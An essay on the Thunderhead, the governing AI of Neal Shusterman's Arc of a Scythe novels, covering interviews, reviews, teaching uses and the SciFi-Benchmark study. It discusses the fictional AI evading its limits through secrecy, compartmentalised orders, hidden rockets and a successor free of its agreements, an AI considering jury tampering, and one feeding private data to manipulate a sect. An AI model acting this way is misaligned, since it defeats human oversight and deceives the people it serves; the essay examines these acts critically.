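In GeekMom's 2018 interview *Neal Shusterman*, the interviewer objects more bluntly that the Thunderhead thinks it is compassionate but is really patronizing, and loves people only when they do what it believes is right. Shusterman disagrees. He says that it loves humanity unconditionally, feels pain when people hurt themselves, and is close to being "an artificial God" in the best sense. In his view, it will never hurt people "by definition", because otherwise it would be just another evil AI. He adds that by the end of the second book it has learned that it can't coddle humanity forever.

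This answers only half of the charge, because love can be unconditional and still patronizing. After Endura the Thunderhead goes on healing everyone, which supports Shusterman, but it also labels almost everyone unsavory for something a few scythes did. It seems to care for people however they behave, but to talk to them only when they behave well.

In the same interview, Shusterman defines compassion as love plus empathy, and empathy as understanding how somebody feels. The Thunderhead lacks this empathy for Greyson, the person it loves most, when it can't see why his terror during the kidnapping mattered.

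The Thunderhead's attitude to work is patronizing too. In the second book it explains that it finds people jobs that machines could easily do, because "the illusion of purpose is critical to a well-adjusted society". When Publishers Weekly asked about this, Shusterman mentioned an article about city trains that run themselves but still have conductors, who could fall asleep without anyone noticing. He said that once AI does everything better, people become mostly useless, but "we must not be allowed to feel that way!"

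An unneeded job may still give someone colleagues and a reason to get up, but people who don't know that their work is for show can't decide whether they would prefer an honest life of leisure. Unneeded jobs also fit poorly with the fourth step of the argument, that people grow by failing, because failure at such a job doesn't matter. The former Nimbus agents do better on the atoll. The Thunderhead can't see the place, so it needs them to do real work there, and Loriana grows from a junior agent into the person running the project.

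### Stepping back while holding the plan

The Thunderhead's silence only resembles the fifth step, because it gives up nothing but conversation. It still controls the machines, watches nearly everyone and makes the largest decision in human history without telling humanity. Publishers Weekly's *The Toll (Arc of a Scythe #3)*, a review of the novel, describes the Thunderhead as secretly building something "game-changing". The Thunderhead tells Greyson that humanity must be "pushed out of the nest" and does the pushing itself.

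The Thunderhead had good reason to keep the plan secret, since announcing it would probably have doomed it, given what scythes did to the earlier colonies. The living crew members choose whether to board, but the people whose stored minds will wake up in Tonist bodies never agreed to go. The Thunderhead could have asked the memory constructs it keeps of them with little risk of scythes overhearing. However, a construct forgets each conversation, so it is hard to say how much its consent would count.

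SuperSummary reads the plan more generously. It argues that the second novel made AI look like the only thing free from corruption, and that *The Toll* corrects this by spreading authority among many people, each of whom plays a part. But playing a part doesn't give them authority over the plan. Workers at three factories make components without knowing what they are for. Loriana knows much more, but she works from finished blueprints. Astrid comes closest to sharing authority when she begs Cirrus to let one ship's dead remain Tonists, and it agrees.

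Cirrus was also supposed to have learned that people need to make their own mistakes, but it limits how many the thirty people on a ship can make. It must destroy any ship whose society turns toxic beyond repair, and it judges for itself when that has happened.

### Getting round the limits

The hardest part of the book to accept as a lesson in governing AI is that the Thunderhead evades the limits people set for it, builds a successor that those limits don't bind, and turns out to be right. A hostile AI planning its escape could take the same steps. An honest official who pieced them together would have found that the Thunderhead had stopped talking to nearly everyone and split its orders among factories so that no one at any of them understood the job. It was also building rockets in the one region people had hidden from it, and writing a new version of itself free of its old agreements.

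The Thunderhead's obedience to the letter of the law wouldn't settle whether its rule is good. The Arc of a Scythe Wiki describes its laws as impossible for it to break, so keeping them reveals nothing about its character. Its actions where no law applies reveal more, but they are also the hardest to supervise.

One defense is that the rules had become harmful. They stopped the Thunderhead from saving 30,000 people in a stadium, and following them in spirit would have meant leaving everyone within Goddard's reach. Another defense draws on BookPage, where Shusterman says the Thunderhead itself realized it shouldn't control death. If the Thunderhead set that limit, it has more right to reinterpret it. This second defense doesn't cover the blind spot, which the founders created because they wanted something the Thunderhead couldn't touch.

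Goddard uses loopholes too. He gets permission to slaughter Tonists by narrowing the definition of bias, and in the BookPage interview Shusterman condemns people who "manipulate the rules to their own ends" by clever interpretation. The Thunderhead does the same through most of *The Toll*, and the only difference in the story is that its ends are good. A rule that allows workarounds for good ends is useless unless somebody can tell whose ends are good, and both Goddard and the Thunderhead would claim that they can.

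The novel gets past this by stipulating that the Thunderhead's values are good, stay good for two centuries, and pass to Cirrus. Just as important, readers know this, because they have read the Thunderhead's private thoughts between the chapters of the second book and Shusterman has vouched for the Thunderhead in interviews. People in the story have only the Thunderhead's record, which is real evidence but mostly dates from before it began hiding its plans.

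The story does make a fair case for two narrower claims, that a ruler can meet people's every need and still leave them weaker, and that even a well-meaning ruler can wrong somebody without breaking its own laws. It gives no reason to think that anybody could build such a ruler or recognize one, and Shusterman didn't claim otherwise. He told BookPage that it is hard to trust something as opaque as AI and that people already trust their technology too much. He told Griffiths that he expected real AI to reflect "the best of us, but also the worst of us".

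The cosmologist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI, and two of them are useful comparisons for the Thunderhead, though Shusterman doesn't make them himself. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" manages resources and keeps the peace for everyone's good but heavily restricts freedom. His "protector god" steps in only to prevent catastrophes and otherwise lets people run their own affairs. The Thunderhead starts out as a mild version of the dictator, and Shusterman argues that it should become something like the protector. In *The Toll* it is nearly the reverse of a protector, since it still fixes roads and broken arms but has to stand by during the catastrophes because scythes cause them.

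### Before the Thunderhead

Shusterman has sounded less certain about answers in recent years. In School Library Journal's *Neal Shusterman, Dystopian Optimist* (2024), he says that a moral implies a simple answer and that he doesn't think he knows the answer. *An interview with Neal Schusterman* (Janczarek, 2025) quotes him as frustrated with books that offer simplistic solutions to complex questions. An AI that is right by definition is a very simple solution, although he told Griffiths in 2016 that he only asks questions.

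Shusterman has also become warier of what his AIs might want. In 2018 he described the Thunderhead as having no ego at all. In 2025 he explained on his Substack newsletter why its successors, the copies of Cirrus, can't talk to one another. According to the wiki, his reason was that each should serve its own people and not its own interests, so they apparently need to be kept apart in case they develop an ego.

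In another interview, The Arts Unit's *NSW Premier's Reading Challenge 2025* (2025), Shusterman says he wondered why the world of *Scythe* has only one AI, and what had happened to Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT. He concluded that the Thunderhead "had to have eaten them all". He wanted to show how it decided that everything except itself was malware that it had to destroy to save the world.

That became part of *Rising Thunder*, a prequel published on December 1, 2026, and the first book of a new trilogy. On its *Rising Thunder* page, the publisher, Simon Teen, describes two "diametrically opposed" AIs that both want to protect the world but disagree about what that involves. So each could presumably call itself benevolent and the other malware. In an author's note in Reactor's *Revealing Rising Thunder by Neal Shusterman* (2026), Shusterman says their struggle for dominance felt "eerily resonant"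 with today's AI issues.

The chapter that Reactor printed with the note introduces what is apparently the young Thunderhead. Lizzie Manus is on trial for ending the lives of people whom companies were keeping barely alive in "twi-life" centers. One night a voice in her cell asks her why she did it. It knows what soup she had for lunch on the day of her arrest, and it has been watching the jurors, eleven of whom have already decided she is guilty. It calls itself the Overcast and says it works for nobody, but it can't remember its own name or its earliest days.

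Lizzie offers to explain herself if it gets her acquitted. The Overcast replies that tampering with a jury would be illegal and that it does not break the law, but after a long pause it says "there may be a workaround". The Thunderhead uses workarounds in *The Toll* to save lives, whereas the Overcast is considering one in a criminal trial mainly because it is curious.

The novel also features an AI called Securus. Curtis's review, *Rising Thunder (First Blades #1)* (2026), quotes a passage in which a woman named Selena is talking to it. People no longer thank AI, because billions of thank-yous were using up the output of whole power plants, so they say "Well observed" instead. Selena is about to say this when she realizes that Securus has used her brother's name, which she never told it. It must have looked him up in public records. She thinks of this as "micro-guile" and withholds the compliment.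 In *The Toll*, the Thunderhead feeds Greyson private facts about the members of a violent sect so that they will take him for a prophet.

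## Reviews, readers and use in discussion of AI

Most reviewers liked *The Toll*, but they wrote mainly about Goddard, the Tonists and the plot, and gave the Thunderhead only a few sentences. Kirkus Reviews (2019) called the 640-page novel "long but strong" and "furiously paced". Its reviewer admired the wry treatment of organized religion and the "scathing takedown of political demagogues", presumably meaning Goddard. The reviewer thought the central question of the series was what life means when most deaths are temporary and people can reset their age, which readers could ask just as well if humans ran the government.

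Publishers Weekly called the book a "stellar conclusion" that moves the series onto a grander scale and has a surprising amount of humor for its body count. The reviewer also found it "gently optimistic" about the line between utopia and dystopia. That description fits the colonists' fresh start better than it fits the plagues on Earth.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Neal Shusterman blurs the line between ‘real’ and digital life*, from April 2020, has the longest discussion of AI among these reviews. The reviewer attributes the appeal of a series about licensed killing to Shusterman's thinking about ethics, "particularly regarding AI's role in life-or-death decisions". But the reviewer's evidence is mostly what Shusterman said in 2018, including his description of the Thunderhead as a god in training. The review has little about what the Thunderhead does in the third book.

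The same reviewer warns religious readers about the Tonists, who were harmless, reclusive pacifists in the first two novels. In *The Toll*, the reviewer writes, their religion falls "somewhere between villainous and vaudevillian". This is a fair description of Mendoza and the Sibilants, but it fits Astrid less well because the ending rewards her faith.

### The plan in the background

None of these reviewers discusses the Thunderhead's plan, though Publishers Weekly mentions that it is secretly building something in the Marshall Islands. School Library Journal notes only that it still speaks to no one but Greyson, and recommends the book for its political intrigue, religious fervor and questions about being human. In Black Gate's *Death Reigns and Danger Abounds* (2020), Elizabeth Galewski praises the suspense and sorts the heroes into three groups, all trying to end Goddard's reign. She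 doesn't include the Thunderhead in any of them, though it is doing more than anyone else to get people out of Goddard's reach.

Anyone who knew *The Toll* only from its reviews would think it was about a tyrant and a cult, with a helpful computer in the background. But reviewers of a new novel avoid giving away the ending, so the fact that they say little about the Thunderhead's plan doesn't prove that they found it uninteresting. Kirkus's remark that the book "reaches for the stars" may hint at the plan. SuperSummary's study guide, which is free to reveal the whole plot, does judge it.

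Reviewers and readers often remark that Citra and Rowan are no longer central. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer reports this neutrally, and Publishers Weekly's thinks it gives Greyson and Jeri "space to charm". Readers on Goodreads are less forgiving. One, jessica, loved the series for the way Citra and Rowan interact, and estimates that this is missing from 95% of the third book. Another, Tatiana, calls their roles "minimal, and mostly thankless". Nilufer Ozmekik missed them too but accepts the decision, because she finds stories about one hero saving the whole world absurd. Her defense suits this plot, in which the Thunderhead works mainly through Greyson and Loriana, leaving Citra and Rowan with less to do.

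Readers disagree most sharply about Jeri, whose gender changes with the weather. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer had never read a better portrayal of a non-binary character, while Tatiana, a reader, sees a token added to deliver a message and to "be objectified and used". Tatiana may mean the scene on the container ship, and few other readers object to what the Thunderhead does there, though Greyson makes much the same complaint in the novel.

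### Awards and readership

In 2024 Shusterman won the Margaret A. Edwards Award, which honors a significant and lasting contribution to writing for teenagers. According to School Library Journal, the committee cited the Arc of a Scythe series, including *The Toll*, along with six of his other novels: *Bruiser*, *Challenger Deep*, *Everlost*, *Full Tilt*, *The Schwa Was Here* and *Unwind*. The committee's chair, Valerie Davis, praised Shusterman for stories that center teenagers as "leaders, decision-makers, and agents of positive change", but didn't mention AI.

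School Library Journal lists *Scythe*, the first novel in the series, as a 2017 Printz Honor book, which makes it a runner-up for the Michael L. Printz Award for young adult literature. Time's entry on *Scythe* wrongly credits it with winning the award.

On March 22, 2026, *The Toll* had 176,257 ratings and 24,583 reviews on Goodreads. The ratings averaged about 4.15 out of five, and 79% were four or five stars. The earlier books had more ratings and higher averages in November 2026, when *Scythe* averaged 4.31 from 450,103 ratings and *Thunderhead* averaged 4.37 from 256,764. *The Toll* has about two ratings for every five that *Scythe* has, though the gap would be slightly smaller if the figures came from the same month.

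*Thunderhead* scores higher than *Scythe*, possibly because people who dislike a series tend to stop reading it, which usually raises the averages of later books. *The Toll* scores lower than both, although most of its readers presumably liked the first two books enough to continue. Ratings of three stars or fewer make up 21% of its total, compared with 12% for *Thunderhead*. Readers miss Citra and Rowan, and they also complain about the length, the number of new characters and a timeline that jumps back and forth by years.

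A few readers judge how the story solves the population problem. Tatiana thinks the ending removes any justification for creating the scythedom. She doesn't spell out why, but the founders had another method ready all along. Tharindu Dissanayake, writing in 2021, had expected either a great many deaths or the end of the scythedom, which he thought would be unrealistic, and was pleased that Shusterman found something else. In fact the ending has both, with plagues replacing the scythes.

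In the longer reviews, readers write little about the Thunderhead. Miranda Reads opens with the best-known line from the iterations, about seeing no reason to care about humankind, but doesn't mention the iterations again.

### Teachers, critics and students

People have rarely used *The Toll* to discuss real AI. No AI policy document seems to draw on it, nor does any paper on alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The series does appear in education and in criticism of children's books, where most writers rely on the earlier novels or treat the trilogy as a whole.

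An article on AI in children's fiction in Books for Keeps, a British children's book magazine, comes closest to the subject of the third novel. It treats the Thunderhead and Cirrus as two AI protagonists of a four-book series that includes *Gleanings*. It discusses them alongside Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* and another novel, *Robot Girl*, in which parents come to doubt their faith in technology, as Victor Frankenstein did when he saw what he had made. *The Toll* would make an interesting comparison because its anxious creator is an AI.

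The scholars Delanoy and van der Horst propose using Shusterman's trilogy in language teaching to get students thinking critically about transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies. They observe that young adult fiction mostly shows AI and biotechnology doing harm, while some recent books also show what these technologies make possible. They count the trilogy among these recent books because Shusterman meant it as a utopia. Their proposal concerns the whole trilogy, and immortality and nanites are at least as relevant to it as the Thunderhead's rule.

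*Who has Their Finger on the Pulse of Power and Potential?*, a work held by Trinity College Dublin, is about AI more directly. Its subtitle describes it as an exploration of the "AI Systems in Arc of a Scythe and the Powers that Bind Them". The limits on the Thunderhead are the part of the story most relevant to how people might govern a real AI, and the Thunderhead works hardest to get around them in *The Toll*.

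The series is absent from *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children's Literature* (2025), in which Hamilton and Piper argue that fictional AIs are moving away from a "Pinocchio paradigm", where they long to become human or to win human approval. Their case studies are *The Adoration of Jenna Fox*, *The Wild Robot* and *TrooFriend*. The Thunderhead might have complicated the argument, because it loves having a human body but chooses to give it up.

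Teachers use the first novel more than the third. For *16 Sci-Fi Books That Help Kids Make Sense of the Modern World* (2024), the American education site Edutopia asked teachers for recommendations. Jason Spencer chose *Scythe* because it shows what people dream of AI becoming but "explores what happens if the AI is too good". That is close to Shusterman's own worry about people whom the Thunderhead always protects. In its summary, however, Edutopia wrongly says that the AI selects the people to be killed and that scythes only carry out the killings. In the novels, the scythes choose, and the Thunderhead refuses to. A class that relied on this summary would miss the most important limit on the AI's power.

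In Britain, Tom Tolkien includes Shusterman in his reading list *Books about AI and AI ethics for children and teens*, which he updated in September 2026. In the introduction, he names authors but not their books, and says the best books on the subject avoid "doom, hype and finger-wagging". This is evidence that schools connect Shusterman with AI ethics, but not that they use *The Toll* to teach it.

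Common Sense Media, which advises parents on books and films, has a guide to *The Toll*. Two of its discussion questions are good, but could be asked about a story without an AI. One, about the ending, asks whether humankind should assume that there are reachable planets offering a second chance. The other asks whether people who lived for centuries would think differently about climate change.

The clearest use of the Thunderhead as a model for real AI is *Learning to Love The Thunderhead* (Worst, April 2026), apparently written by a student for what looks like a class blog. Worst writes that the Thunderhead "is what I hope the future of AI to be", and admires its refusal to do the killing itself, its compassion in the private entries of the second book, and its willingness to test whether people do better with less surveillance. All of these examples come from the first two novels. Worst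 also praises the way it experiments by "allowing humans to make the decision without even knowing it". In *The Toll* the Thunderhead again acts without people's knowledge, but it leaves them much less to decide.

### SciFi-Benchmark

AI researchers had an obvious opportunity to use the series in 2025. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) examined whether current AI models would make better decisions than the robots and AIs of fiction. A language model listed works in which a machine behaves well or badly, recalled the key moments, and turned each one into a question with several possible answers, including what the fictional machine did. This produced 9,056 questions. People then judged a small sample of 264 answers to 51 questions. The fictional machines' choices agreed with the human judgments only 21.2% of the time. A current model's choices agreed 79.4% of the time,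 and 95.8% when the researchers also gave it rules derived from the stories.

The list has 824 entries, and none is by Shusterman. It includes two young adult novels by Marie Lu, *Warcross* and *Wildcard*, and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The omission is weak evidence about how useful *The Toll* might be, because the list depends on which titles a language model produced when the researchers asked for them.

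The model also recalls plots imperfectly. Sermanet and colleagues point out that its question about *The Terminator* gives the wrong reason for Skynet's nuclear strike. They accept such errors because they need difficult decisions, not accurate summaries. For *The Toll*, the reasons would matter more. When the model labeled the problematic decisions in its collection, the most common labels were lack of empathy (18.4%) and deception (12%). It could easily label the Thunderhead's secret shipyard as deception if the question left out what scythes did to the earlier colonies.
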